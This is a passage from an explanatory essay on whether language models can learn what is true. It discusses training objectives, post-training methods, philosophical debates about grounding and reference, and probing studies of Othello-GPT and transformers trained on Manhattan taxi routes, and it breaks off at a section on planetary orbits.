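# Can language models learn what is true, or only which words come next?

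## What is a language model trained to do, and what would grounded knowledge of truth be?

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes how likely each possible next piece of text is. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are built on these models, and many people now ask them factual questions and act on the answers. A model that learns from text alone has no senses, and no step in the first stage of its training checks whether a sentence is true. Its answers are still often right, and philosophers and machine-learning researchers disagree about why. Some think the models have learned a lot about the world because people write about the world. Others think they have learned only which words people tend to put after which, so they are right only where most writers are. Both views depend on claims about what the training rewards.

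### Tokens, probabilities and the loss

Language models read and write tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. *Words as Difference Makers* (2026) gives the example of a model that continues a sentence with six tokens: "acquisition", a comma, "justification", another comma, "and", "understanding". At each position the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, given the tokens so far:

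$$P(x_{t+1} \mid x_1, \dots, x_t)$$

To produce text, a program picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

In pretraining, the first stage of training, developers run the model over a huge collection of websites, books, articles and code. At each position, the training program compares the model's probabilities with the actual next token. It then adjusts the network's weights (the numbers that determine what the network computes) to make that token more probable in that context and the others less probable. The program measures error in nats using the cross-entropy loss, which is the average of $-\ln p$ over all positions, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the actual next token. A probability of 1 gives a loss of 0 at that position, 0.5 gives 0.69, and 0.01 gives 4.6.

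Take the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, though plenty of people believe it is Sydney. Suppose that 70% of the texts containing "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney", and treat each name as one token. If the model gives "Canberra" the probability $q$ and "Sydney" the rest, its average loss is

$$L(q) = -0.7 \ln q - 0.3 \ln (1-q)$$

The loss is lowest where $0.7/q = 0.3/(1-q)$, which gives $q = 0.7$ and a loss of 0.61 nats. Pretraining therefore rewards a model for matching the texts, including their mistakes. A model that puts 0.99 on the true answer has a loss of 1.39, because it puts only 0.01 on "Sydney", the answer in 30% of the texts. A model that splits its probability evenly between the two cities has a lower loss, 0.69.

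Context in real prompts can change these probabilities. If the sentence appears in an encyclopaedia article, perhaps 99% of comparable texts say "Canberra", and the loss in that context is lowest when the model gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.99. Pretraining can therefore favour a network that picks up the marks of careful writing, because they help to predict the next word. Even without such context, a chatbot that always takes the most probable token will answer "Canberra" every time from the 0.7 model, which looks like knowledge. But if 70% of writers said "Sydney" instead, the same procedure would yield "Sydney" every time, at exactly the same loss. Making the model larger does not by itself remove this problem. *Words as Difference Makers* notes that the loss falls in an almost law-like way with more parameters, data and computing power, but in this example a lower loss means that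 the probability of the more common answer is closer to 0.7.

### What post-training changes

Pretraining produces a base model. *The Philosophy of Language Models*, a survey by the philosophers Millière and Buckner (2026), describes this model as "a highly capable but hardly useful completion engine". It continues text plausibly but does not reliably follow instructions or hold a conversation, so developers train it further by any of several methods.

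Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which uses worked examples. People write or select good responses to a set of prompts, and the model trains on these, typically with the same cross-entropy loss as before. If every example about Australia says "Canberra", the new text moves the lowest loss to $q = 1$. Any truth the model gains at this stage comes from the people who chose the examples.

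Developers next train the model on human preferences. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) describes one method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Developers select prompts, including factual questions with only one true answer, and the model generates several outputs for each. Human workers rank the outputs by explicit norms, which typically include honesty or truthfulness alongside helpfulness and harmlessness. A second network, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and the developers then adjust the language model so that its outputs score well with the reward model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Stanford researchers introduced in 2023, does not use a separate reward model. It trains the language model on pairs of answers, raising the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, with a frozen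 copy of the starting model as the baseline.

Both methods train the model to give answers that raters rank highly. If a rater is comparing answers about Australia's capital, the ranking will shift the model toward "Canberra" if the rater looks it up, or toward "Sydney" if the rater shares the common mistake.

For some tasks, a program can check the answer without a rater, by comparing a final number with a known solution or running code against tests. These verifiable rewards let developers train a model on a very large number of attempts. One common method is group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek introduced in 2024. The model produces a group of answers to the same question, the checker scores each one, and training makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable. Developers use this sort of training to get models to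 write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. Millière and Buckner attribute this behaviour to a specific post-training stage in the most advanced models.

Now suppose a checker scores answers to the Australian question, giving 1 for "Canberra" and 0 for "Sydney". The average score is $q$. The model that was ideal in pretraining scores 0.7, and the confident model that had more than twice its loss scores 0.99. In a group of ten answers with seven correct, each "Canberra" scores 0.3 above the average and each "Sydney" 0.7 below it, so every round of training moves probability towards the true answer. A later reward can therefore favour truth over matching the proportions of answers in the texts, but only if the checker's answer key is correct. If the key listed "Sydney", the same training would move the model towards "Sydney". Only experiments can show whether a model that becomes more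 accurate on the checked questions also becomes more accurate on unchecked ones.

### Three claims in "it only predicts tokens"

People often dismiss the question by saying that a language model only predicts the next token. This can be a claim about the model's output format, its training objective, or the mechanism inside the network.

Every model described so far, before and after post-training, produces its answers one token at a time, but this format doesn't determine how the model arrives at an answer. A historian typing an answer also produces it one character at a time.

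In pretraining, a language model is trained only to predict which words come next. *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* (2025) describes this objective when it says that language models aim to model the distribution of tokens in text, "not to evaluate truth". But the description no longer fits a model that developers have trained further with rankings or an automatic check. Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) make this point in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors* by comparing two household products. Play-Doh began as a wallpaper cleaner and became a toy once its makers began to add colours and moulds for children. WD-40 was developed to displace water. Many people use it as a lubricant, but according to the paper, its makers never reworked the basic product for that use, so it is still a water displacer. They argue that language models resemble Play-Doh because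 developers go on to optimise them for tasks such as answering questions and giving advice. That seems right, but it leaves open what the new function is. Their own list includes satisfying users and keeping an agreeable tone, neither of which is the same as being correct.

The claim about mechanism is the contentious one, and neither the format nor the objective establishes it. Millière and Buckner call it the "redescription fallacy" to infer that, because pretraining minimises prediction error, a model only predicts tokens and therefore cannot reason or do anything else sophisticated. To predict well after "The keys to the cabinet", a model should prefer "are" to "is", even though the nearest noun is singular. Researchers have found information about grammatical number in models' internal activations, and when they erased it, the models got worse at making verbs agree with their subjects.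 The prediction here depends on an internal state that tracks a feature of the sentence. This evidence is about grammar, so it doesn't show that models have anything similar for facts about Australia.

Grzankowski and his co-authors also ask why a model trained on baseball is good on the no-hitters of the 1970s but poor on whisking eggs, when it predicts the next token in both cases. Someone who holds that models only predict the next token can correctly reply that the training texts differed. But that doesn't explain how the network organises what it took from those texts, which is the subject of the dispute about mechanism.

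In *Talking About Large Language Models* (2022), Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, sets out a careful version of the sceptical reading. He argues that someone who gives a model the words "The first person to walk on the Moon was" and gets back "Neil Armstrong" has really asked which words are most likely to follow that sequence in the public body of text. The same holds for "Twinkle twinkle" and for a sentence about where Frodo Baggins went after the ring was destroyed. A reader sees a fact about the Moon, a line from a nursery rhyme and an event in a novel, which relate to truth in quite different ways, but for the bare model each is a likely continuation. Shanahan concludes that knowing that "Burundi" tends to follow "The country to the south of Rwanda is" differs in kind from knowing that Burundi is south of Rwanda. A person who makes the geographical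 claim can look at a map, ask someone better informed or argue the matter out, but the bare model cannot. He accepts that the model encodes knowledge, but only in the sense that an encyclopaedia does.

Shanahan's argument is persuasive about what pretraining trains a model to do, but two further steps in it are weaker. First, he holds that a bare model's internal mechanisms, whatever they are, cannot be sensitive to whether its word sequences are true. He infers this from the training objective and the model's lack of access to the world. But if careful writers use true statements differently from false ones, a network could in principle learn to register the difference, and whether any network does so is a matter for experiment. Second, he treats fine-tuning as a slight skew of the distribution, so that the implicit question becomes which likely words the raters would approve of. This describes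 RLHF well but fits training with a verifiable reward less well, because whether a program passes its tests depends neither on what people tend to write nor on what they like.

In *Still "Talking About Large Language Models"*, Shanahan (2024) denies the reductionist intent that some readers saw in his earlier work and says that his subject was the proper use of words such as "belief". For him, the basic use of such words is in situations where, for example, someone looks to see whether a pot is full of water and adjusts what they say accordingly. A simple chatbot cannot look, but the need for caution in using the word gradually lessens as developers add image input, web retrieval, the ability to run code, or a robot body. The answer may therefore differ between a bare model and the larger system built around it, so anyone making a claim about what "the model" knows should specify which of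 the two they mean.

### What "grounded" can mean

Many sceptics say that language models lack grounding. The cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad gave the classic version of this worry in 1990. Someone who knows no Chinese and has only a Chinese–Chinese dictionary could look up one string of symbols after another forever without learning what any of them stands for. "Grounding" has since acquired several meanings. Coelho Mollo and Millière distinguish five, and work on summarisation and document-based question answering uses a sixth, listed last in this table.

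| Sense of grounding | What it connects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Referential | A word or internal state and the thing it is about | "Paris" and the city |
| Sensorimotor | A word and representations of perception and action | "Football" and the sight of a pitch or the movement of kicking |
| Relational | A word and other words | "Bachelor" and "unmarried" |
| Communicative | One speaker's understanding and another's | Asking someone to rephrase an ambiguous remark |
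| Epistemic | An expression and a store of information | A medical program that looks up rules for diagnosis |
| Context | An answer and the evidence in the prompt | A summary that adds nothing to the article |

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that only referential grounding answers Harnad's worry. Linking a word to an image in the same system connects one representation to another, but doesn't explain what makes the image an image *of* anything. Links between words don't explain what the words are about either. Shared understanding between speakers presupposes that their thoughts are already about something, and linking words to database entries gives the words meaning only if the entries already have it. In *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, Cojocariu (2026) agrees that referential grounding is the relevant kind but considers the problem unsolved, whereas Coelho Mollo and Millière propose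 that fine-tuning on norms such as truthfulness can supply the missing link to the world.

A text is grounded in its context when the source supplied supports it, whether or not it is true. *Fine-Grained Detection of Context-Grounded Hallucinations Using LLMs* (2025) includes a short passage on Neil Armstrong and a one-sentence summary of it, which adds that he walked on the Moon on 20 July 1969. The date is the standard one, but the passage does not contain it, so the summary is true but ungrounded. A faithful summary of an article that calls Sydney the capital of Australia would be grounded but false. A company that reports that its model gives grounded answers may therefore mean only that the answers match the documents supplied.

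### Three questions in place of one

Asking whether language models can learn what is true raises at least three questions, and a yes to one doesn't guarantee a yes to the others.

The question of referential grounding is whether a model's states are about the world. A model whose states are about the world can still make many errors, and only such a model can be wrong about the world at all. For example, "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is the model's mistake about a city only if "Sydney" in its output refers to Sydney. Otherwise, the sentence is just a string that readers take to be a mistake. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that models' states can be about the world, but they explicitly do not claim that models know anything or have a conception of truth.

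*Are its answers reliable?* Researchers can test this by counting how many answers match the facts, without first settling on a theory of meaning. The result applies only to the questions asked. A model that answers "Canberra" 99% of the time when asked for Australia's capital is reliable on that question, but this may indicate little about its reliability on last week's news or a disputed dosage.

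Reliability alone may not amount to knowledge. A good encyclopaedia is reliable, but Shanahan observes that anyone who says it "knew" something is using a figure of speech. A person who knows Australia's capital also seems to have some sensitivity to the facts. If the government had settled elsewhere, or good evidence of a move had turned up, the person's answer would have changed for that reason. Philosophers disagree about how much of this sensitivity knowledge requires. Researchers can partly test for it in a language model by changing the evidence in the prompt, the training texts or the activations inside the network, and checking whether the answer changes when it should.

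## Can words learned from text alone refer to the world?

The doubt about reference is older than language models. Harnad raised it in 1990 about classical AI programs, which manipulated symbols according to rules. These rules depend only on a symbol's shape, so they work equally well whatever the symbol stands for. Users may read the symbols as statements about patients or chess pieces, but Harnad asked how the symbols could mean anything without the users' interpretation. He called this the symbol grounding problem. His learner with the Chinese–Chinese dictionary faces the same problem. Coelho Mollo and Millière follow Harnad in calling meaning "intrinsic" if a system's states would have it without an interpreter, and "extrinsic" if people merely read it into them.

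Harnad's own solution is to ground some words in perception and action. On his view, a person grounds the word "apple" directly by being able to recognise and handle apples. Few words need to be grounded this way. In later work on the structure of dictionaries, he and his colleagues found that someone who had grounded about a thousand words could learn all the others from definitions. But a dictionary would be useless to a learner with no grounded words, and a model trained only on text starts with none, although it has vastly more to read than a dictionary.

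Language models represent each token as a vector, a long list of numbers, rather than as an arbitrary symbol. Training moves these vectors so that words with similar uses end up close together. But the vectors still relate words only to other words, so Coelho Mollo and Millière think Harnad's worry returns as what they call the vector grounding problem. They add that the problem doesn't arise for a photocopier, because a copied letter means what its writer meant. Most sentences a language model produces are new, so they can't get their meaning from an earlier writer in this way.

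### The octopus argument

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller gave the best-known argument that meaning cannot be learned from text alone. As *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) reports, they define form as any observable realisation of language, such as marks, bytes or movements of the mouth. They take meaning to be the relation between form and something outside language, especially what a speaker intends to communicate. A language model's training data contain only form, and Bender and Koller argue that no learner could work out from form alone what it relates to outside language. In a passage quoted in *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021), they conclude that language modelling "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning".

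Bender and Koller illustrate this with a story. Two English speakers, stranded on separate islands, exchange messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it gets very good at predicting what each person will reply. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in place of one of them. It may get away with this for a while. Then a message arrives about how to build a coconut catapult, and Bender and Koller expect the octopus to be stuck, because it has no experience of coconuts or catapults.

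That prediction now looks wrong. Coelho Mollo and Millière note that current language models often give plausible answers to such questions, and in their own version of the story the castaways may never notice the swap. But a good answer about catapults doesn't refute the argument. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) compares the case to the Turing test, in which a program tries to pass for a person in conversation. Programs have passed such tests without being widely accepted as intelligent, because people tend to decide that the test was flawed. Bender and Koller can likewise say that answering questions fluently is a flawed test of understanding, so the argument's premises need to be examined separately from the story.

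One definition of meaning is the relation between linguistic form and communicative intent. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) observes that this definition excludes any system that handles only form, whatever the system can do. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* points out that, under this definition, a translation program could build a rich internal model of the world from text alone, consult it for every sentence, and still have no access to meaning. The paper accepts the proof that meaning can't be learned from text alone under some mainstream definitions of meaning, but not all.

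One alternative draws on Gottlob Frege's distinction between an expression's reference, the thing it picks out, and its sense, roughly the way it presents that thing. "The morning star" and "the evening star" refer to the same planet but differ in sense. *On the Semantics of Large Language Models* (2025) argues that a model's representations can have something like sense even if they have no direct reference. Millière and Buckner describe a similar reply from Piantadosi and Hill, who hold that a concept gets its meaning from its role among other concepts. "Justice" and "perpetual motion machine", for example, are meaningful without a clear referent.

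These replies are effective against the claim that models learn no meaning, but they help less in showing whether "Canberra" in a model's output refers to the actual city. A reader can draw all the right inferences about a fictional city in a novel, so correct inferences don't by themselves show that a word refers to a real place.

A base model trained on text has only form in its training data. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* reads Bender and Koller as allowing that images and other data might make a difference, especially if the octopus in their thought experiment could cooperate with people in shared situations. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) points out that post-training can add a new kind of information, because developers can fine-tune a model on outputs labeled "true". The sentence "Sydney is the capital of Australia" doesn't contain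 its own label, so someone has to check something else to supply it. A defender of Bender and Koller could say that, for the network, the label is just more form. But in that sense the light reaching a person's eye is only light, and it still carries information about the room because it depends on what is there, as the label can depend on whether the sentence is true.

*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) offers experimental evidence against the claim that nobody can recover meaning from form. Representations that one network learns from raw text can closely match those that another learns from images after a linear transformation, which roughly means rotating and stretching one space to fit the other. So the way people use words preserves much of how things resemble one another in pictures. The paper presents this as evidence against the claim that grounding requires sensory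 supervision. That conclusion seems premature, because researchers usually fit such a transformation using words they have already paired with pictures, and those pairs supply the link that the octopus lacks. Philosophers have also known since the 1920s that structural matches between two collections are easy to find, so a match alone cannot establish what a representation is about.

Bender and Koller asked whether models understand language. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (2025) separates this from the question of whether models have internal representations of real things. A model's words might refer to real things even if the model doesn't understand language.

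### Reference through a community of speakers

People regularly refer to things they have never met and know almost nothing about. Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained this in the 1970s with an externalist theory of reference. Somebody names a thing, others pick the name up and pass it on, and later uses refer to that thing because the chain leads back to it. The speaker can even be badly wrong about the thing. In one of Kripke's examples, the only thing most people believe about Peano is that he discovered certain axioms of arithmetic, which Dedekind had in fact found first. If "Peano" meant "the discoverer of those axioms", these people would be saying something true about Dedekind, but they are saying something false about Peano.

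Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this theory to language models. A model's inputs are strings of text with histories. People wrote "Peano" in books and on websites because earlier people had used the name, and those uses lead back to the man. If a model's outputs continue the chain, its "Peano" refers to him too. Mandelkern and Linzen say only that such histories may be enough. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* supports them with the case of Aristotle, to whom living people are connected only through texts and testimony. It also acknowledges that people, unlike models, can perceive many other things for themselves.

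Kripke required a speaker to intend to use a name as others had used it, and philosophers disagree about whether a model needs such an intention. Names with no history pose another problem. Millière and Buckner describe a case from Lederman and Mahowald in which a model draws a picture out of text characters and invents names for its parts. No chain in the training data leads to those parts, because they did not exist until the model drew them. Lederman and Mahowald suggest that the model may have intentions, if attributing them to it gives the most workable explanation of its behaviour. The philosopher Pepp suggests that it may have a more primitive ability to single out an object.

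The externalist reply is persuasive for ordinary names like "Canberra". But it applies equally to the word "Canberra" in a printed atlas, and no one thinks an atlas has states of its own that are about the city. Lederman and Mahowald largely accept the comparison. On their basic account, language models are cultural technologies whose outputs inherit meaning from the people who wrote the training text. This explains how the words refer, but leaves open Harnad's question of whether a system's own states could be about anything.

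### Information and selection

In an article published in its final form in February 2026, Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that language models' internal states can be about the world. They draw on teleosemantics, a family of theories that explain what a state is about partly by what it is for. On their account, a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing and a selection process kept the state because it carried that information.

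Smoke carries information about fire because fires cause smoke. Some neurons in the visual cortex carry information about edges because seeing an edge activates them. The causal chain can be much longer. People see cats and write about them, their texts shape a model's weights, and a question about cats then produces a particular pattern of activity in the network. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) argues that, because such a chain exists, even a simple causal theory of representation may not rule out reference in language models. Coelho Mollo and Millière likewise point out that people learn about quarks and ancient cities through books, diagrams and instruments. They concede that a language model differs substantially from an animal because it depends on such intermediaries for everything.

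To represent something, a state must be able to misrepresent it, so carrying information isn't enough. Smoke carries information about fire but can't be mistaken about it. Millière and Buckner illustrate the problem with a frog that has a brain state usually triggered by flies and sometimes by bees. If the state is about whatever triggers it, then it means "fly or bee" and the frog never makes a mistake. The history of selection solves this. If earlier frogs survived because the state helped them catch flies, then its function is to detect flies, and it misrepresents when a bee triggers it. Training can give a network's states functions in the same way.

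Many readers will find it hard to accept that nothing in this account requires senses. Coelho Mollo and Millière try to weaken that resistance with a thought experiment. Scientists fit millions of babies with a brain implant, the sensorigraph, which records everything they perceive and every movement they make for the rest of their lives. Engineers then train a network, the S-model, to predict the next few seconds of a recording from the stretch before it, much as language models are pretrained to predict text. Given the start of a recording, the trained S-model can continue it indefinitely, with sights, sounds and movements that no one could tell from those of a real life.

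The S-model has ample sensorimotor grounding, since it connects "coconut" with the look and feel of coconuts, but it has never encountered one. It learned by predicting recordings of other people's experience, just as the octopus learned by predicting other people's messages. So anyone who denies that the octopus's words refer because it has access only to what people produced should say the same of the S-model. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that the recordings hold far more information about the world than text does, but they consider this a difference of degree. The thought experiment makes a good case that rich sensory data and reference are separate matters. It gives no reason to think that language models refer, because a sceptic can deny reference to the S-model as well.

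Their positive case is strongest for fine-tuning. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that one of the norms in fine-tuning is factual accuracy, which depends on how the world is. Suppose two internal states influence what a model says about Australia's capital. One reflects the city that people name most often, which in this example is Sydney. The other reflects where the parliament sits. Raters who look up the answer reward "Canberra", so training strengthens the second state's influence. That state persists because it carries information about the capital, and carrying this information becomes its function. The argument covers only subjects on which the fine-tuning favoured accuracy.

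Coelho Mollo and Millière are more tentative about pretraining. People can describe one state of affairs in an enormous number of ways. They argue that training should favour networks that encode the state of affairs and use it to predict the descriptions, because this takes far fewer parameters than memorising each one. They find this most plausible in domains with strict rules, such as board games, where researchers have found network states that track the position on the board. Most text has no such rules. Where most writers are wrong, pretraining will usually favour a state that tracks what they write over one that tracks the facts.

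On this account, adding a camera or a body doesn't guarantee reference. A model with image input may represent only patterns of pixels if training never selected its internal states for tracking what the camera was pointing at. Coelho Mollo and Millière make the same point about a language model that sends commands to a separate system that moves a robot. They find newer robot models more interesting. These train on images, language and movements together, and some of their internal states persist because they help the robot act successfully.

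### Raters, thermostats and borrowed grounding

Raters can reward an answer only for seeming true to them, so those who wrongly believe that Sydney is Australia's capital will reward that answer. Training may therefore give a model's states the function of tracking what raters approve of. Cojocariu develops this objection by comparing the model with a frog. A frog whose detector fires at shadows goes hungry whatever anyone believes, whereas a model can be rewarded for giving a misinformed rater the wrong answer. He concludes that the model's history of selection is connected to the world only through the raters' own connection to it.

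The objection is right about misinformed raters, but I don't think it holds for careful ones.

A pupil who learns capital cities from a teacher's ticks and crosses is learning about capital cities, provided the teacher ticks answers because they are correct. The same can be true of a model when raters look things up, because the facts then explain the ratings, and the ratings explain which of the model's internal states survived training. But the raters' beliefs may match the facts on every training question, in which case selecting for truth and selecting for approval would produce the same model. Only a case in which the raters are wrong and training still rewards the truth could separate the two. This cannot happen when raters are the only judges, but it can happen with a verifiable reward, such as whether code passes its tests.

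A different objection is that the two conditions are too easy to meet. Readers raised it in comments on the Brains Blog, a philosophy site where Coelho Mollo and Millière had summarized their article. One wrote that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it. Another, Wojciech Kryszak, brought up the PID controller, a device that can hold an oven at a set temperature by continually correcting the measured error. Engineers tune the controller until it works, and people again judge whether it does. Even a simple thermostat seems to qualify. The bend of its metal strip carries information about the room's temperature, and manufacturers chose the strip for that reason. The strip can also indicate the wrong temperature, for instance when the sun shines directly on it.

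Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that the strip represents temperature, since on their view representing something does not require understanding or a mind. Millière and Buckner also allow that a designer's intentions may give the states of some artificial systems their functions, which would seem to cover thermostats. But if a metal strip can be about the temperature, then a chatbot whose states are about Canberra has met only a modest standard, and people who hoped grounding would distinguish thinkers from machines will need another criterion.

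Cojocariu argues for a more demanding standard. A cat stalking a mouse tracks its position, speed and path, and the mouse matters to the cat, without any language. Similarly, a child encounters cats before she learns the word "cat", which then attaches to a connection she already has. Cojocariu calls this connection basic grounding. Language models have only the relations between words, and he argues that no amount of skill with these can supply the missing encounters. He also holds that no test conducted in language could distinguish real grounding from sufficient mastery of language. If he is right, a model without basic grounding could be as accurate in conversation as a person who has it.

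Harnad's account has to explain how people can refer to Aristotle, whom no living person has encountered. He can answer that people understand the name through words like "man" and "teacher", which they have grounded in experience. A model trained only on text has no words grounded in this way. This is probably the sceptics' best point, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that such a model lacks this grounding. The dispute is about whether indirect links to the world depend on some direct ones. The examples of quarks and Aristotle can't settle it, because the people who refer to them have plenty of direct links to other things.

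Floridi, Jia and Tohmé (2025), in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models*, argue that models circumvent the grounding problem by exploiting content that people have already grounded. They compare two routes from a person's question to a set of claims about the world. The person can consult reliable writing and interpret it, or can prompt a model and interpret its output. For a person in situation $h$, let $P_{\text{human}}(h)$ be the claims that an ideal reader could draw from the writing, and $P_{\text{AI}}(h)$ the claims that a reader draws from the output. The model is sound in that situation if

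$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

The framework links people directly to the world through experience but gives the model no such link. It counts any claim in the model's set that is missing from the human set as a hallucination, so soundness means agreeing with what good human sources support. If those sources all listed Sydney as Australia's capital, a model that repeated the claim would count as sound even though the claim is false.

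Coelho Mollo and Millière agree with much of this, since they also trace a text-only model's links to the world through people. They disagree with Floridi and colleagues about whether such links can give the model's own states content. The formal comparison of the two routes cannot settle this disagreement, because it deliberately leaves out the network's statistical workings, where Coelho Mollo and Millière look for content, and has the user assign meaning to the output.

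### Referring and being right

Even if a model's words refer to the world, it can still wrongly call Sydney the capital of Australia. The selection account allows for such errors, because a state whose function is to track the capital can fail to do so, just as a frog's fly detector fails when it responds to a bee.

Millière and Buckner describe how researchers could look for this kind of failure inside a network, using grammar as their example. Suppose a model gives a singular subject a plural verb. Researchers train a probe, a small classifier that predicts from the network's activations whether the subject is singular or plural. If the probe predicts "plural" for this sentence, they shift the activations towards "singular" and leave everything else unchanged. If the model then chooses a singular verb, they have some evidence that an incorrect internal state caused the mistake. They still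 need a theory of function, such as the selection account, to justify calling the state incorrect. The same method, applied to facts, could help distinguish a model that represents the wrong city as the capital from one that represents the right city but writes the wrong one.

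## What do models learn about the world from text, and what does the lack of senses cost?

Researchers have also read and then edited a network's activations to test whether it represents facts about a world outside the sentence. The best-known case is a network trained only on lists of moves in a board game.

### A board inside the network

In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each move must trap one or more of the opponent's discs between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves therefore doesn't directly show the current colour of each disc, because a disc placed as black may later have turned white.

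Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small network called Othello-GPT to predict the next move in such lists. It had 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can move, but nothing in the data indicated that the tokens stood for squares or which squares were neighbours. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still 0.02% when the researchers left out every training game that began with one of the four opening moves.

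They then trained probes to predict from the activations whether each square was empty, black or white. The best probe got 1.7% of squares wrong. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe got 26% wrong, so the probe wasn't simply computing the board itself.

To test whether Othello-GPT used this information, Li and colleagues edited the activations until the probe's output changed for one square, without changing the list of moves. Across 1,000 positions, the network's predictions after the edit had an average of 0.12 errors when compared with the legal moves on the altered board, while the unedited predictions had 2.68. The edits worked just as well on 1,000 boards that no legal game can produce (0.06 errors against 2.59). It is hard to see how memorized sequences could give the right moves for these boards.

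These probes were nonlinear, and simpler linear ones got at least 20% of squares wrong. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) found that this was because Othello-GPT codes discs as "mine" or "yours", relative to the player at each move, rather than black or white. A linear probe works with that coding, and adding a vector to the activations is enough to control the predicted moves. According to *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), later work agrees that the network first updates its representation of the board and then derives the legal moves from it. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (Yuan and Søgaard, 2025) tested seven language models, including Llama-2 and Qwen2.5, on the Othello task and concluded that all of them had learned the board's layout.

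So training on sequences can produce more than a table of which tokens follow which. But Othello is a very favourable case because the rules determine exactly which moves are legal and random play reaches every part of the game.

In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark gave Llama-2 models, which were trained on ordinary text, the names of places and historical figures and used linear probes to predict coordinates and dates from the activations. Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, describe the spatial finding as a map of the world that appears when one projects a model's internal vectors onto a suitable plane. Text evidently contains a good deal of geographic information. But a probe can find coordinates that the network never uses, and later researchers tested how useful these internal maps are.

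### Taxi routes through Manhattan

A network can also predict well with a poor model of its world, or none. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, show this with a variant of Connect 4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the whole grid is full. If the grid is 1,000 rows high, a program that picks a column at random, without keeping track of the game, makes a legal move in more than 99% of positions, because columns are rarely full. A model that is nearly always right may therefore be far from recovering the rules, although Vafa and colleagues prove that a model with exactly the right set of next moves in every position has recovered them.

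Their main test used taxi journeys in Manhattan, on a network of 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. They turned each journey into an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers (the type of network behind current language models) to predict the next direction. One model was trained on shortest routes, another on shortest routes after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on random walks. All three nearly always predicted a legal turn, and the one trained on unaltered shortest routes found the shortest route for 97% of new journeys.

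Vafa and colleagues then asked for something that single turns don't reveal. Let $q(s)$ be the taxi's state after route $s$, meaning its current intersection and its destination, and let $L(s)$ be the set of continuations that the model accepts. With a coherent map,

$$q(s_1) = q(s_2) \;\Rightarrow\; L(s_1) = L(s_2)$$

The compression test checks whether the model recognizes that two routes ending at the same corner allow the same continuations. The distinction test checks whether the model can tell two different states apart by finding the continuations that are legal from only one of them. The researchers also replaced some of the model's turns with other legal turns, as roadworks might, and counted how often it still produced a valid route.

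| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (recall) | Valid routes with 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Shortest, altered lengths | 1.00 | 0.05 | 0.24 | 0.03 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Vafa and colleagues reconstructed a map from the random-walk model's routes, and it had streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. For comparison, they inserted random mistakes into correct routes at the same rate, and the resulting map was much closer to Manhattan. They found a similar pattern in chatbots. GPT-4 solved all their puzzles about seating three people in three chairs, but scored only 0.21 on compression because it often accepted different further clues after two sets of clues that left the same arrangements open.

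In *World Modeling in Transformers* (September 2026), Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas reported that the random-walk model does contain an accurate map. From its activations they could identify 99.6% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. They also "teleported" the taxi by subtracting the vector for its current intersection and adding the one for another. The model then chose the correct turn for the new intersection in 93% of 200 test cases, compared with 8% when they used the vectors of random intersections.

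They attribute the strange reconstructed map to the model losing track of the current position. Thousands of intersection vectors overlap in a small part of the activation space, and the signal for the current position weakens on long journeys when the destination is still far away. Another intersection's vector can then dominate, and the model chooses a turn that would be legal at that intersection. They inspected 146 pairs of routes from the compression test. In every pair, the activations gave the correct shared intersection for both routes, even though the model failed the test on 94 of them. Strengthening the position signal raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69, which is still well short of 1, so the diagnosis may not cover everything.

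The reply's defence works only for the random-walk model. In the two models trained on efficient routes, Beckmann and colleagues could identify just 13% and 17% of intersections with the same accuracy. Both models did represent the direction of the destination, which gets a taxi a long way on ordinary journeys without a map. Vafa and colleagues had found a similar difference in Othello, where a network trained on random games did well on their tests and one trained on championship games did badly.

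This matters for language models because people choose to write about what is useful or surprising, much as drivers choose good streets. The comparison is imperfect, since a large collection of text is far more varied than a set of shortest routes. But it suggests that a model's picture of the world will be least reliable where people have had little reason to write, and that testing it on ordinary questions won't reveal the gaps.

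### Planetary orbits

Johannes Kepler could predict where the planets would be because he had found that their orbits are ellipses. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force between two masses $m_1$ and $m_2$ at distance $r$:

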